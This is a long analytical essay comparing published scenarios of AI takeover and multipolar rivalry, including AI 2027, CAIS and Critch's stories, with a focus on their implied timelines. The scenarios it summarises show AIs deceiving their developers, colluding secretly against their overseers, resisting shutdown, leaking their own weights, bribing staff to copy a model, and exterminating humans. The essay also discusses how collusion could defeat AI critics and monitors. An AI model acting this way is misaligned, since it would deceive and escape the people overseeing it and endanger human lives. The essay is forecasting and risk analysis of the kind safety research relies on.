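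Davidson tried to build the most convincing version of the scenario. In it, there are about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs, whose people gradually stop wanting AI that tells them the truth. He found this coherent but unlikely. He thought it might take many decades of cultural change for everyone to die, which is longer than Critch allowed.

A defender of the paper replied that people can own things in name without controlling them. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from a customs service that dates to about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in taxes and could spend the money, but now he can't. Another commenter pointed out that British monarchs noticed they were losing this power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. That looks more like a series of takeovers over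 centuries than a gradual drift.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, has continued to argue that solving alignment would not be enough. An 80,000 Hours interview with him raises the possibility that the resources needed to support one person could instead run virtual beings who are more sympathetic, perhaps millions of them. Keeping "legacy" humans alive might then look irresponsible.

### Two AIs in charge

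Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wrote more dated stories in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper describes five ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all humans. It presents them as possibilities that people can still prevent, so their dates are weaker evidence of what Critch expects than his 2024 forecast.

| Who intends to kill | Dates in the story | Who is left in power |
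|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030, and most remaining people die within a few years of the end of farming | Many robots with legal and political rights |
| States | None | Rival drone fleets, at least for a while |
| Companies | Robot fleets can sustain their own production by 2029, and most people die within months of a later biological attack | Unclear |
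| Small groups of people | None | Unclear |
| AI | Companies start selling AGI in late 2026 | Two AGI systems |

The first story resembles the production web, except that the robots gain rights. People befriend them, some countries ban owning them, and AI politicians win elections. Robots eventually outvote humans and outbid them for land, and solar panels replace farms. Most people die "within a few years" of the worldwide abandonment of farming, which has no date in the story. If that happened soon after 2030, most people would die well before the 2040s, when Critch forecasts the last deaths.

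In the story about states, governments program their drones to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses a line. Each attack sets off a larger one, and a country's machines keep fighting even as its people die out. The rival machines outlive the people they were supposed to defend, though perhaps only briefly.

The last story comes closest to ending in a single power. The public distrusts AGI, so companies keep it in closed facilities and let only supposedly narrower AI act freely. One of these narrower systems, which runs a social media service, starts to worry about its own survival. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AGI company, obtains a copy of the company's AGI and asks the copy to take over the internet and upgrade it. The two systems then announce that they are in charge. A large minority of people accept them as a government and win a world war with the AIs' help.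 Later the AIs build an economy that doesn't need people and use the survivors as raw material.

Critch and Tsimerman called the pair an oligarchy. Its two members never disagree in the story, and after the war nobody else can threaten them. They meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton if they reliably act together, but the world has two powers if either could still turn on the other. It is unclear from the story which is the case. The story also has no dates after late 2026, so we can't work out how long the takeover or the war lasted.

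## Why does Drexler's world of AI services have no end date?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubted that advanced AI had to be made up of powerful independent agents like the ones in Critch's last story. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes an economy in which superhuman AI consists of many services, each with a limited job. It explains how such a world could stay stable, but doesn't estimate when it would begin or how long it would last. Drexler's essays since 2024 add conditions under which rivals could live together, but they don't give dates either.

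### Services that build services

Drexler's standard example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot of history, chemistry and sport, but its task ends when it has translated the text. In his *Book Review* of the report on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagined a Google Translate that could handle hundreds of languages and complicated multilingual puns but was still only a translation app.

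Drexler called the full collection comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. It can do anything people want because some of the services develop new ones. If a customer needs an AI that designs bridges and nobody has made one, existing services can find out what the customer wants, suggest designs, train a system, test it and monitor it in use. In a 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that the "comprehensive" in CAIS corresponds to the "general" in AGI. Customers could still order an agent, a system that plans and acts in the world, but "agents are not central, they are products."

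Drexler reasoned that AI will gradually automate every human task, including the tasks that make up AI research. Progress could then become as explosive as in Bostrom's takeoff, but the improvement would happen across many tools and laboratories rather than in a single machine that rewrites itself into a superintelligence.

### Why no machine would get far ahead

Drexler thought developers would have little reason to build a general agent that improves itself, because it would be riskier than AI services without being able to do anything more. Anyone with software good enough to build such an agent could use the same software to speed up ordinary AI development, and would probably do that first.

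He also expected any dangerous system to exist alongside many equally capable ones. Developers can copy a successful design, train it on different data and use it for different purposes, so a breakthrough produces many capable systems at about the same time. He estimated that a computer performing a quadrillion operations a second probably has at least the raw capacity of a human brain, and perhaps 10 to 1,000 times as much. If so, running a very capable AI would not require rare hardware, although developing one might still take enormous computing power.

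Bostrom wrote about AI "superpowers" in areas such as hacking and strategy. Drexler pointed out that, by Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if it far exceeds everyone else combined. An AI that could break into any computer from 2019 would have no such advantage over defenders with equally good AI.

But the services model doesn't guarantee several owners. Drexler acknowledged that automated research was compatible with strong centralization, and that very fast progress based on private tools could open wide gaps between competitors, which could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. One company or state could own all the best services, and the world would be unipolar even though no single AI was in charge. Whether that happens depends on the length of the lead and the speed of progress, which Bostrom compared in 2014.

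### Competing systems and collusion

In Drexler's world, people don't need to trust every AI, because one system can propose a plan while others look for flaws in it or suggest alternatives. The systems could conspire to deceive people, and Drexler listed conditions that make this easier or harder.

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | The plot can succeed without everyone | One defector can ruin the plot |
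| Backgrounds and goals | Similar | Different, and sometimes opposed |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to all | Made once, and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Limited and uneven |

He argued that developers would often choose the conditions in the right-hand column anyway. They get better answers from several different systems than from one, and a critic is more useful if its task is to find mistakes. They can also run a fixed copy of a model on each problem, so that it has no memory of earlier problems and cannot build up an understanding with the other systems. A system clever enough to think of conspiring should also see that a critic might expose it.

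This argument is good for the case Drexler chose, a set of AI advisers whose information people control. It is weaker for AI systems that run factories and armies, because they would deal with one another repeatedly and see many of the same events. A revolt might also succeed without all of them, as in Christiano's story of failures that spread during a war.

Checking plans has limits too. A commenter on *the open agency model*, a later description of AI systems organized much like a human institution, argued that a system's written plan could be deceptive, so people would also need to examine what happened inside the model as it wrote the plan.

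### Living with hostile superintelligences

Drexler thought so many people want to build AGI that somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it. He therefore had to explain why superintelligent agents with goals opposed to ours wouldn't take over.

Drexler's reason was that the services would come first, giving defenders time to prepare. They could hold simulated contests between AI attackers and AI defenders, under physical assumptions that favor the attackers. Then, before any dangerous agent existed, they would give the real defenders far more resources than they appear to need in the contests. Afterwards they would watch for threatening physical capabilities, such as a hidden weapons factory, and intervene when necessary. A hostile agent would then face defenders as intelligent as itself and much better equipped.

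Drexler's argument depends on AI services arriving before agents and on how long the gap between them lasts. He gave reasons to expect that order but never estimated the length of the gap. If it is a few months, the defenders may not finish in time. He set aside the political questions of how the world would reach this state, writing only that they "raise further questions regarding potential paths forward", which is the closest he came to describing the transition.

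It is also unclear whether the result would still be multipolar. Drexler called the security services impartial but left open who would control them and whether the world would have one legal system or several. A single worldwide service could amount to a singleton. If each bloc ran its own defenses and none could overcome the others, the same technology could preserve the rivalry indefinitely.

### Would the tools turn into agents?

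The writer Gwern Branwen's well-known objection to plans of this kind is that economic pressure turns tools into agents. Suppose one investment firm has an AI that recommends trades and a competitor has an AI that makes them. The first firm must wait for a person to approve each trade, so it loses money until it lets its AI trade too. The EA Forum post *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk* reached a similar view of CAIS, that advanced AI need not be agentic by default but there may be pressure to make it so.

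Drexler accepted this for decisions where speed matters, such as missile defense and financial trading. He thought strategy was different, because quality matters more than speed and mistakes are more serious. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer a leader several excellent options, and even a hurried leader can pick one. Leaders can also approve rapid responses in advance. The United States has planned its nuclear strategy over decades, yet it allows a very fast counterstrike.

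This reply is convincing about presidents and company boards, who will want to keep their authority. It is less convincing about the many decisions made below them, such as setting prices and choosing suppliers, where the pressure that wore down Critch's imaginary board would apply. Leaders could keep the final say over strategy while gradually losing influence over what their organizations do.

Another version of the objection is about ability rather than economics. *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a LessWrong post, argues that a system able to complete long, difficult projects will behave as if it wants things. An AI that spends two years building a factory will meet obstacles nobody foresaw, and it must keep finding ways around them to reach the same result. One participant objected that people can plan how to destroy the world without wanting to do it. The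 reply was that this shows only that a planner need not want that particular outcome, not that it could plan without wanting anything at all.

Drexler answered this kind of argument in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay in his newsletter, AI Prospects, that cites *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He argued that evolution gave animals a drive to survive because those without one left no descendants, whereas developers select AI models for how well they do tasks. A model can pursue a goal during a task without having a lasting goal of its own. Long projects don't require such a goal either. Human institutions put people on the Moon by dividing the work among planners, decision-makers and teams with fixed budgets, and no single person understood or controlled all of it.

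If Drexler is wrong about this, his world becomes more dangerous but doesn't necessarily become unipolar. Thousands of tools belonging to rival owners could turn into thousands of agents, which might go on competing for a long time.

### Would one integrated system work better?

Richard Ngo, who doubted that Christiano's AIs would revolt together, objected that integrated systems would outperform a collection of services. A wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes him in its entry on *Eric Drexler* as saying that Drexler emphasizes modular systems, which are supposed to be less dangerous because they are made of separate parts, while Ngo expects unified AGIs.

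The evidence since 2019 is mixed. A single large language model can translate, write software and plan a project, making it more general than the translation service in Drexler's example, which favors Ngo. But developers routinely combine models with search tools, separate checkers and other software. The wiki entry also quotes a judgment that Drexler's report has aged unusually well in the era of language models.

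Drexler later applied the services model to language models in *reframing superintelligence llms 4 years* and described general intelligence as something a flexible system of services can have. In *AI Prospects*, he lists a June 2025 essay whose summary adds that even being a generalist becomes a specialized role. This makes the theory compatible with general models but harder to test, because almost any AI product could count as a service.

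### How today's agents compare

Benaich (2026) found in *The State of AI Report 2026* that AI agents were doing valuable work in software and science. Companies now sell agents as a main product. In AI Prospects, Drexler disagreed that this refutes his view, describing "agentic" systems as workflows organized around tasks.

Much of a typical coding agent's design does fit Drexler's picture. The agent receives a job, uses several tools and stops when it has finished. Its developers trained the underlying model beforehand, and the model usually doesn't retrain itself while it works. Thousands of copies can do unrelated jobs for different customers.

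The fit is worse on the point most important to Drexler's safety argument. If a company uses copies of one model to write, review and test a program, the reviewer has the same training as the writer and may share its faults. Drexler listed this kind of similarity as making collusion easier. Using models from several developers would help, unless the developers had trained them in much the same way.

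Users can also give an agent a goal with no natural end. Drexler himself described an AI with internet access and instructions to maximize the money flowing into certain accounts. It might bet on a company's shares falling and then bring them down by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Today's designs don't prevent an owner from asking for this, although developers try to train their models to refuse.

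*My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, described Drexler's view as an ecology of AI systems. In the same issue, Clark predicted that the internet would become a predator-prey ecology of people, agents and data-collecting programs, with some people trying to poison the data. That world also has many systems, but it is much less orderly than Drexler's.

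### The owners can still fight or unite

Even if AI services are perfectly obedient, their owners may want to conquer one another. Drexler acknowledged in 2019 that human organizations using AI services would eagerly pursue resources and power. His later essays are largely about why states might decide against conquest.

One reason is abundance. In AI Prospects, Drexler argued that if AI could make the world's resources a thousand times larger, securing that growth would matter more than getting 90% of them instead of 50%. He assumed that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of value.

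Some invented numbers show what this argument can do. Suppose two equal powers have one unit of wealth each, and peaceful growth would give each of them 1,000. A power that successfully seized 90% of the larger total would have 1,800:

Value of an equal share = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9

Value of a 90% share = ln 1,800 ≈ 7.5

If a failed attempt ruined the growth and left the attacker with its original unit, worth ln 1 = 0, the attacker would need a 92% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. But if failure left it with 10% of the larger economy, a 73% chance would be enough, the same as for equal shares of an economy that didn't grow. So on Drexler's own assumption, abundance discourages a bid for dominance only if the bid endangers the growth, and it gives a state that expects a quick and bloodless victory no extra reason to hold back.

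Drexler argued that no state could be justifiably confident of such a victory. Each would be unsure how fast AI was advancing, what its rivals had built in secret and how a conflict between AI systems would turn out. He thought this uncertainty would probably last until it was too late to change course.

Drexler didn't expect abundance and uncertainty to bring peace on their own. States would also need defenses that work and a way to verify that nobody was preparing to strike. He proposed inspections that reveal specific facts without exposing other secrets, for example by using AI to remove sensitive details from what inspectors see. States could then deploy defensive systems together, quickly enough and on a large enough scale to make attack pointless. He preferred this to deterrence, which he considered fragile.

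These conditions could support either a lasting rivalry or a singleton formed by treaty. Drexler's argument is about avoiding war and domination, and it doesn't require the number of powers to stay the same.

He also declined to give dates for any of it. The synthesis is explicitly not a prediction, and in it he wrote, "I don't know which possibilities will become real, or when". In *Rethinking Our Options*, another AI Prospects essay, he warned that the time for understanding and action is limited. That warning is about how long people have to influence the transition, not how long the rivals would coexist afterwards.

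Drexler has reason to be careful about dates. A commenter on *how and why to read drexler on ai* cited a review of thirty-year predictions that seven futurists made in 1995. The review ranked Drexler last, and he had expected mature nanotechnology and uploaded minds by 2026.

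## How soon does rivalry end in the dated scenarios published since 2025?

Drexler declined to put dates on his world, but other writers have dated theirs. The best-known dated scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which follows an AI race almost month by month through 2027 and 2028. In both of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs end their rivalry with a deal. In one ending, the deal comes ten months after the first AI that outperforms every human at AI research appears. In the other, it comes between four and 15 months after that AI appears. A 2026 follow-up with more competitors reaches a deal in three months.

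These estimates are implied and depend on what counts as the end of the rivalry. In all three endings, the AIs reach an understanding well before a single system is in charge. In one, the governments that own the AIs keep arming against each other after the AIs have secretly reached an agreement.

### The story up to October 2027

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and his coauthors, the leading American company is OpenBrain and the leading Chinese one is DeepCent, both fictional. The other American companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI, and anyone who has them can run it. By August DeepCent is only two months behind.

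OpenBrain uses its AI mainly to speed up AI research. It has a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and, by September, Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. The company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed. They make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week, and would go faster if they didn't have to wait for computing power to run experiments. At that pace, they make more than eight years of ordinary progress in two months.

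In the scenario, China's DeepCent is only a short time behind OpenBrain but has little chance of catching up on its own. China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, while American companies together have 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%.

Agent-4 is also secretly working against its makers. Researchers find evidence of this, and someone leaks their memo to the press in October. A committee of company leaders and government officials then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, with a 6–4 majority in favor in one ending and against in the other.

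### The race ending

If the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain. AI that is much better than the best human at every mental task arrives in December 2027. DeepCent is now three months behind, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. The Americans refuse because they are winning. In the scenario, that month is probably humans' last with any plausible chance of keeping control.

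DeepCent's new model, DeepCent-2, is mildly superhuman in early 2028. It understands what Agent-5 is up to because it would do the same in Agent-5's position. The two have different goals, but sometime in 2028 they agree to support each other against the humans. After that, the arms race between their countries is useful to both AIs. Each warns its own side's generals about the other side's terrifying new weapons and gains control of more factories and drones as a result. By the end of the year, the two countries are producing a million robots a month.

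In 2029 the governments agree to end the buildup and replace both AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which the two AIs designed together. Consensus-1 carries out a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, though the public believes it wants both countries to flourish. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, leaving no rival.

Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. The AIs make their secret agreement four to 15 months later, and Consensus-1 replaces them 16 to 27 months after Agent-4's arrival. The ranges are wide because the story gives few months for events in 2028 and none for those in 2029. Humans play little part in events for most of this period.

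Agent-5 has little apparent reason to share anything with DeepCent-2. By mid-2028, the equivalent of a century has passed inside the Agent-5 collective since the start of the year, and it is far more capable than DeepCent-2. The American government turned down a deal when its lead was smaller. Bostrom's 2014 reasoning implies that Agent-5 would disable its rival.

AI 2027 says only that the AIs didn't want to have to fight each other. A better explanation may be that DeepCent-2 can offer to help disempower the humans in China, which China's government did not, and that it knows enough to expose Agent-5 if the two fall out. That would give a weaker AI some bargaining power for as long as humans could still interfere, but not for long afterwards.

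### The slowdown ending

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. The copies then contradict one another's lies, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. It trains a new series of models, starting with one that thinks in plain English so that people can check its reasoning.

OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 the race between the two countries is at its closest, with the American and Chinese AIs about equally capable. By then the president has ended the competition among American companies, using emergency powers to close the AI projects of the five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The sale raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

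Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate. The talks fail because neither government wants to look weak or trusts the other to comply. OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent and slowly pulls ahead again. In February 2028 its AI speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold, while American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%. The American AI gives the president three options: do nothing, race until the United States can crush China, or make a deal. He chooses to race. In April OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4.

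In July 2028, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without its owners' knowledge. It admits that it doesn't care about China and asks what Safer-4 will offer for its cooperation. Safer-4, which does serve the Americans, gets most of the resources in space and freedom to act on Earth. DeepCent-2 gets the rest of the resources in space, plus a few percent extra for letting the United States overthrow the Chinese government. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty.

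Both countries begin replacing their chips in August with ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI. The new chips are still a minority in October. Around 2030, a bloodless, AI-assisted coup removes the Chinese Communist Party from power, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

The rivalry between the AIs lasts seven months if counted from when they are evenly matched, or ten months if counted from Agent-4's arrival. Safer-4 had been superintelligent for only three months when it made the deal. But the rivalry lasts more than 13 months if it is counted as ending when Consensus-1 runs most of the chips, and over two years if it is counted as ending when China stops being an independent power.

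Even the world government may not settle who is in charge. In the scenario, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the American AI in 2028, and it might either hand that control to Congress or keep it for good. The scenario predicts that the members will have fought this out among themselves before 2030.

### How AIs that distrust each other make a deal

The two AIs in the slowdown ending don't trust each other, but they don't need to, because fighting would destroy things they both want. They also want different things, so they have plenty to trade. DeepCent-2 wants computing power and interesting research projects forever, and is happy to pursue them far from Earth.

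The hard part is making sure neither side breaks the treaty once it gets stronger. In the scenario, the two AIs solve this by together designing a third AI whose first priority is to enforce the treaty, regardless of later orders or retraining. The countries then replace their old chips, at the same rate and under inspection, with new ones that can run only this AI.

Suppose 30% of each country's chips are running the new AI when one side decides to cheat. That side would have to fight all of the other's AI infrastructure and 30% of its own. Each further batch of chips switched to the new AI makes cheating harder. Either country could hide some old data centers, but most of its own machines would soon be used to find them.

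This only works if someone knows how to give a superintelligence a goal that it will keep. AI 2027 assumes that the AIs will have solved this problem by then, and notes that a method for making an AI follow a company's rules should also make it follow a treaty. In the race ending, Agent-4 solves the problem because it wants its successor to be loyal to it.

The arrangement offers the least protection at the start. Before the first chips are in place, neither side can stop the other from changing its mind, and in the slowdown ending the American advantage is growing every week. Political scientists often treat a rapid shift in power as a cause of war because the rising side can't credibly promise to be generous later, so the declining side may prefer to attack while it still can. A rising side that expects to be unbeatable in three months also has a good reason to delay the first shipment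 of chips.

In the story, the danger of nuclear war makes a deal attractive even to the stronger side. The AIs divide space according to their relative strength, without much haggling, and neither makes the kind of irrevocable demand that worried Bostrom. Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* broadly accepted the technical timeline but included tensions between AIs among the considerations the original had left out.

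### More competitors and a faster deal

*AI 2027* gave OpenBrain a comfortable lead over its American competitors. By the start of 2026 several companies seemed to be close to the front, and *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reworks the story on that basis. Its main author worked with Kokotajlo and Lifland. In the new version, OpenBrain leads two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by only a month, and this time Agent-4 resists being shut down.

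Agent-4 appears in September 2027, as before. It expects its makers to discover that it is working against them, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. China's leading AI, Deep-1, is also secretly disloyal, and the two form something like a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of each run DeepCent's systems together, so neither can easily do without the other. With Agent-4's help, Deep-1 soon becomes the much stronger Deep-2.

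The three American companies become one within weeks. NeuroMorph joins Elaris in October, and in November the president sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, whose AI, Elara-3, is loyal to humans.

At the same time, more governments get very capable AI. After the Americans shut it down, Agent-4 publishes its weights online on November 5 and offers its services to countries that fear American domination. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. The world is less multipolar than it looks, because all of these governments rely on copies of the same AI, which is using the governments to build up its own power.

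In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, an Iranian drone swarm attacks an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates on December 4. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they know the Americans will soon outgrow them. When the United States responds with restraint, they contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in return for a share of space. Deep-2 takes half of space, Agent-4 takes a quarter, and Elara-3 takes the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies.

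The three AIs then design a Consensus-1 of their own. They estimate that making enough chips for it will take nearly a year, so in January 2028 countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power as a stopgap. Consensus-1 is running on most of the world's AI chips by the end of the year. Counting from when Agent-4 appears, the deal comes after three months, and Consensus-1, which enforces it, is in place after about 15.

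The terms of the deal look far too generous to the weaker side. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 had a 10% chance of winning everything, a guaranteed share of a little over 10% should have been enough for them, but they got 75%. The author explains this by saying that Elara-3 is cautious and wants to prevent deaths, while the other two are willing to gamble. That might justify a large concession, since losing even a small gamble could kill billions of people. But an American president would probably not agree to it so quickly.

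In comments published with the scenario, Kokotajlo expressed similar doubts, calling its pattern of upheaval followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a world war. He still took the story seriously because things like this happen quite often in his team's tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies.

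In the story, an AI's mistake kills four hospital patients and sets off protests and new laws. One reader thought the story greatly overestimated how much the public and the government would care. He or she expected such deaths, and even proof that a leading AI was disloyal, to be forgotten within days. If so, the government would take longer to merge the American companies, and more of them would still be competing when superhuman AI arrived.

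Whether this deal ends the multipolar world depends on the definition. The AIs survive and go their separate ways in space. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* described Consensus-1 as ruling the Earth, with robotic police to stop anyone from taking more than their share. An enforcer that strong fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

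### A takeover without a rival

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes hardly any rivalry between AIs. One AI, called U3, becomes superintelligent and secretly gains control of its developer's computers. It spreads to rival countries and to networks that nobody controls. It then uses fabricated intelligence reports to start a war between the major powers, releases biological weapons and confines the few survivors to places it manages.

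The two years in the title of Clymer's story are the time it takes for AI to take over. The world has rival states until the war, but only one independent superhuman AI that matters, and it has copies of itself inside the rival countries. The story is therefore close to the outcome Bostrom described in 2014, in which the first project to complete takeoff never faces an equal.

### A decade of rivalry by agreement

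*AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in July 2026, has the longest rivalry of these scenarios. It describes an outcome the group wants, in which the United States and China follow a plan to slow down together. In the scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development under Plan A would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. Companies in more than one country would move slowly towards superintelligence, with inspections to check that nobody was speeding up. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, called a joint regulatory regime the linchpin of the plan.

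This implies that several developers of very capable AI would coexist for at least ten years, from 2030 to 2040. They could coexist for longer, because reaching superintelligence in 2040 doesn't require any of them to have defeated the others. The authors recommend this outcome rather than predict it, though they think it plausible enough to aim for.

Even with the slowdown, the world economy could double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Ten years at that rate would contain ten doublings, as many as Hanson expected in his em era of a year or two.

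Readers of the AI Futures Project announcement disagreed about how long such an agreement could hold. One asked what would happen if someone found a way to build superintelligence with very little computing power. Both governments could then run one in secret, and each would know the other could too. Another pointed out that the AI Futures Project expects the treaty to break down eventually, and hopes that research on controlling AI will be far enough ahead by then. A third thought that restricting the supply of chips might by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

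These disagreements are mostly about how easy it is to hide an AI project. If superintelligence requires enormous data centers, inspectors can find them, and the rivals may stay roughly level for a long time. If it doesn't, a secret breakthrough on either side could abruptly end the ten years.

### The dates side by side

The table measures time from the first superhuman AI researcher, where the scenario has one. It leaves out Critch and Tsimerman's account of two AIs ruling together because it has no dates late enough to use.

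| Scenario | First superhuman AI | Comparable rivals | How the rivalry ends | Implied length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | September 2027 | From early 2028, though the American AI is far ahead | Secret agreement in 2028; Consensus-1 replaces both AIs in 2029 | 4–15 months to the agreement, 16–27 to a single system |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | September 2027 | Evenly matched in December 2027 | Agreement in July 2028; chip replacement starts in August | 10 months to the agreement, more than 13 to a single system |
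| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | September 2027 | October to December 2027 | Agreement in December 2027; Consensus-1 on most chips by the end of 2028 | 3 months to the agreement, about 15 to a single system |
| Clymer | Within two years | None | One AI spreads through the rival countries | No separate period of rivalry between AIs |
| AI Futures Project, the 2040 plan | Superintelligence in 2040, or 2030 without a treaty | Several developers through the 2030s | No end date | At least 10 years (lower bound) |

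The year in which a scenario ends is where its author chose to stop, so it gives only a lower bound on how long any rivals still standing would last, not a forecast. Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* covers 15 years, and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on decentralized technology, has set scenarios in 2035.

The number of rivals can also rise. In one of the scenarios from the European think tank CFG, investors lose interest in giant data centers while European governments spend heavily to catch up. A European company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders before the end of the year. The logic is the same as in Bostrom's technology races, where the follower always caught up unless the leader got out of reach first.

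### When the authors changed their dates

*AI 2027* was published in April 2025, and its authors have changed their forecasts several times since. At publication, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030. In July 2025 they revised their forecast, which pushed the median back by another year and a half.

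Kokotajlo then brought his median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, within three months of publishing a new forecasting model, and Lifland made a similar change. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028.

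None of these changes came with a new estimate of how long rivalry would last. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the 2026 scenario, suggests that the authors wouldn't expect that length to change much. It keeps the 2027 dates to avoid changing too many things at once, and says that much of the story would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035. On this view, how fast AI improves once it starts doing the research matters more than the year. If everything happened three years later, Agent-4 would appear in September 2030 and the deal would come that December.

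The forecast takeoff may itself have become longer. In the race ending of AI 2027, superintelligence follows Agent-4 by three months. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028, and superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the scenario without a treaty. Those dates are roughly one to two years apart, though the comparison is loose because one is a forecast and the other comes from a story. A longer takeoff would give a competitor two or three months behind more time to stay in the race, so a multipolar period that begins with the first superhuman researcher would probably last longer too.

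### How much of the pace comes from a model?

Some dates in AI 2027 have much more support than others. The events of 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. For 2027, the scenario estimates how long each step between milestones would take if only humans worked on it, then adjusts for the speedup from AI. For example, a step that would take people four years takes about a month if AI makes research 50 times as fast.

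AI 2027 describes AI improving over that year from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything, but it also calls a pace up to five times faster or slower plausible. If the rest of the slowdown ending sped up or slowed down by the same factor, the time from superhuman programmer to deal would be between three months and nearly seven years, instead of 16 months.

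The rest of the scenario wouldn't lengthen as evenly, though, because much of it depends on factories. The authors estimated that a fully robotic economy would at first double in about a year. They based this on several comparisons, including that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in under a year and that the whole human economy takes about 20 years to double. Manufacturing also limits the pace in the 2026 scenario, where treaty-compliant chips are estimated to take nearly a year to make. Such limits make it unlikely that a single system could replace all the others within days, however fast the AIs think.

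The dates of the deals have the least support. Kokotajlo and colleagues compared predicting the strategy of superhuman AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but they don't appear to have calculated when two AIs would make a deal. In the race ending, the governments adopt Consensus-1 six to 17 months later than the AIs agree to build it in the slowdown ending. Nothing about AI or economics seems to require that gap.

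AI 2027 was drafted one period at a time by asking what would happen next until the story reached an ending, then scrapped and written again. The race ending wasn't aimed at a particular outcome, but the slowdown ending was added to give a more hopeful one. A story written this way has to end somewhere, and a treaty between the last two rivals makes a good ending.

The 2026 scenario shows the same pressure more clearly. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* says that the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and that it held largely because this was easier to model. The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. The result was surprisingly similar to the slowdown ending. The author had taken the idea of Consensus-1 from AI 2027, and couldn't tell whether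 the similarity reflected "some genuinely interesting feature of reality" or a lack of imagination.

The same people worked on both projects, so the three Consensus-1 endings are closer to one opinion than to three. They are good evidence that this group expects rival superhuman AIs to bargain within months, but much weaker evidence that other authors would reach the same conclusion from the same facts.

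CFG built its scenarios more systematically, then discussed them internally and got structured feedback from outside experts. This approach makes it easier to cover a range of possibilities, including slow progress and a third major power. But CFG also consulted the AI Futures Project about AI 2027, so its scenarios aren't entirely independent of that one.

A tally of published end dates also depends on which scenarios people choose to write. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay connected with the Foresight Institute, observes that most plausible scenarios with early AGI lean heavily towards a single center of power. Either a government takes over the AI companies or one AI escapes and dominates. The essay calls for more detailed scenarios in which power stays divided, and the institute has offered to fund them. Until more people write such scenarios, the tally will make rivalry look shorter-lived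 than informed people may believe it to be.

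## What odds have been put on a lasting balance between rival states?

The dated scenarios each describe a single path and give no probability for it. A few people have estimated how likely rival states are to stay evenly matched once superintelligence arrives. The most explicit figure is 25%, from a forum post that counts a balance only if it lasts until the end of this century. Forecasts on related questions about a single winner, posted on forecasting sites, range from 3% to 64%, largely because the questions differ.

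### A one-in-four chance of lasting to 2100

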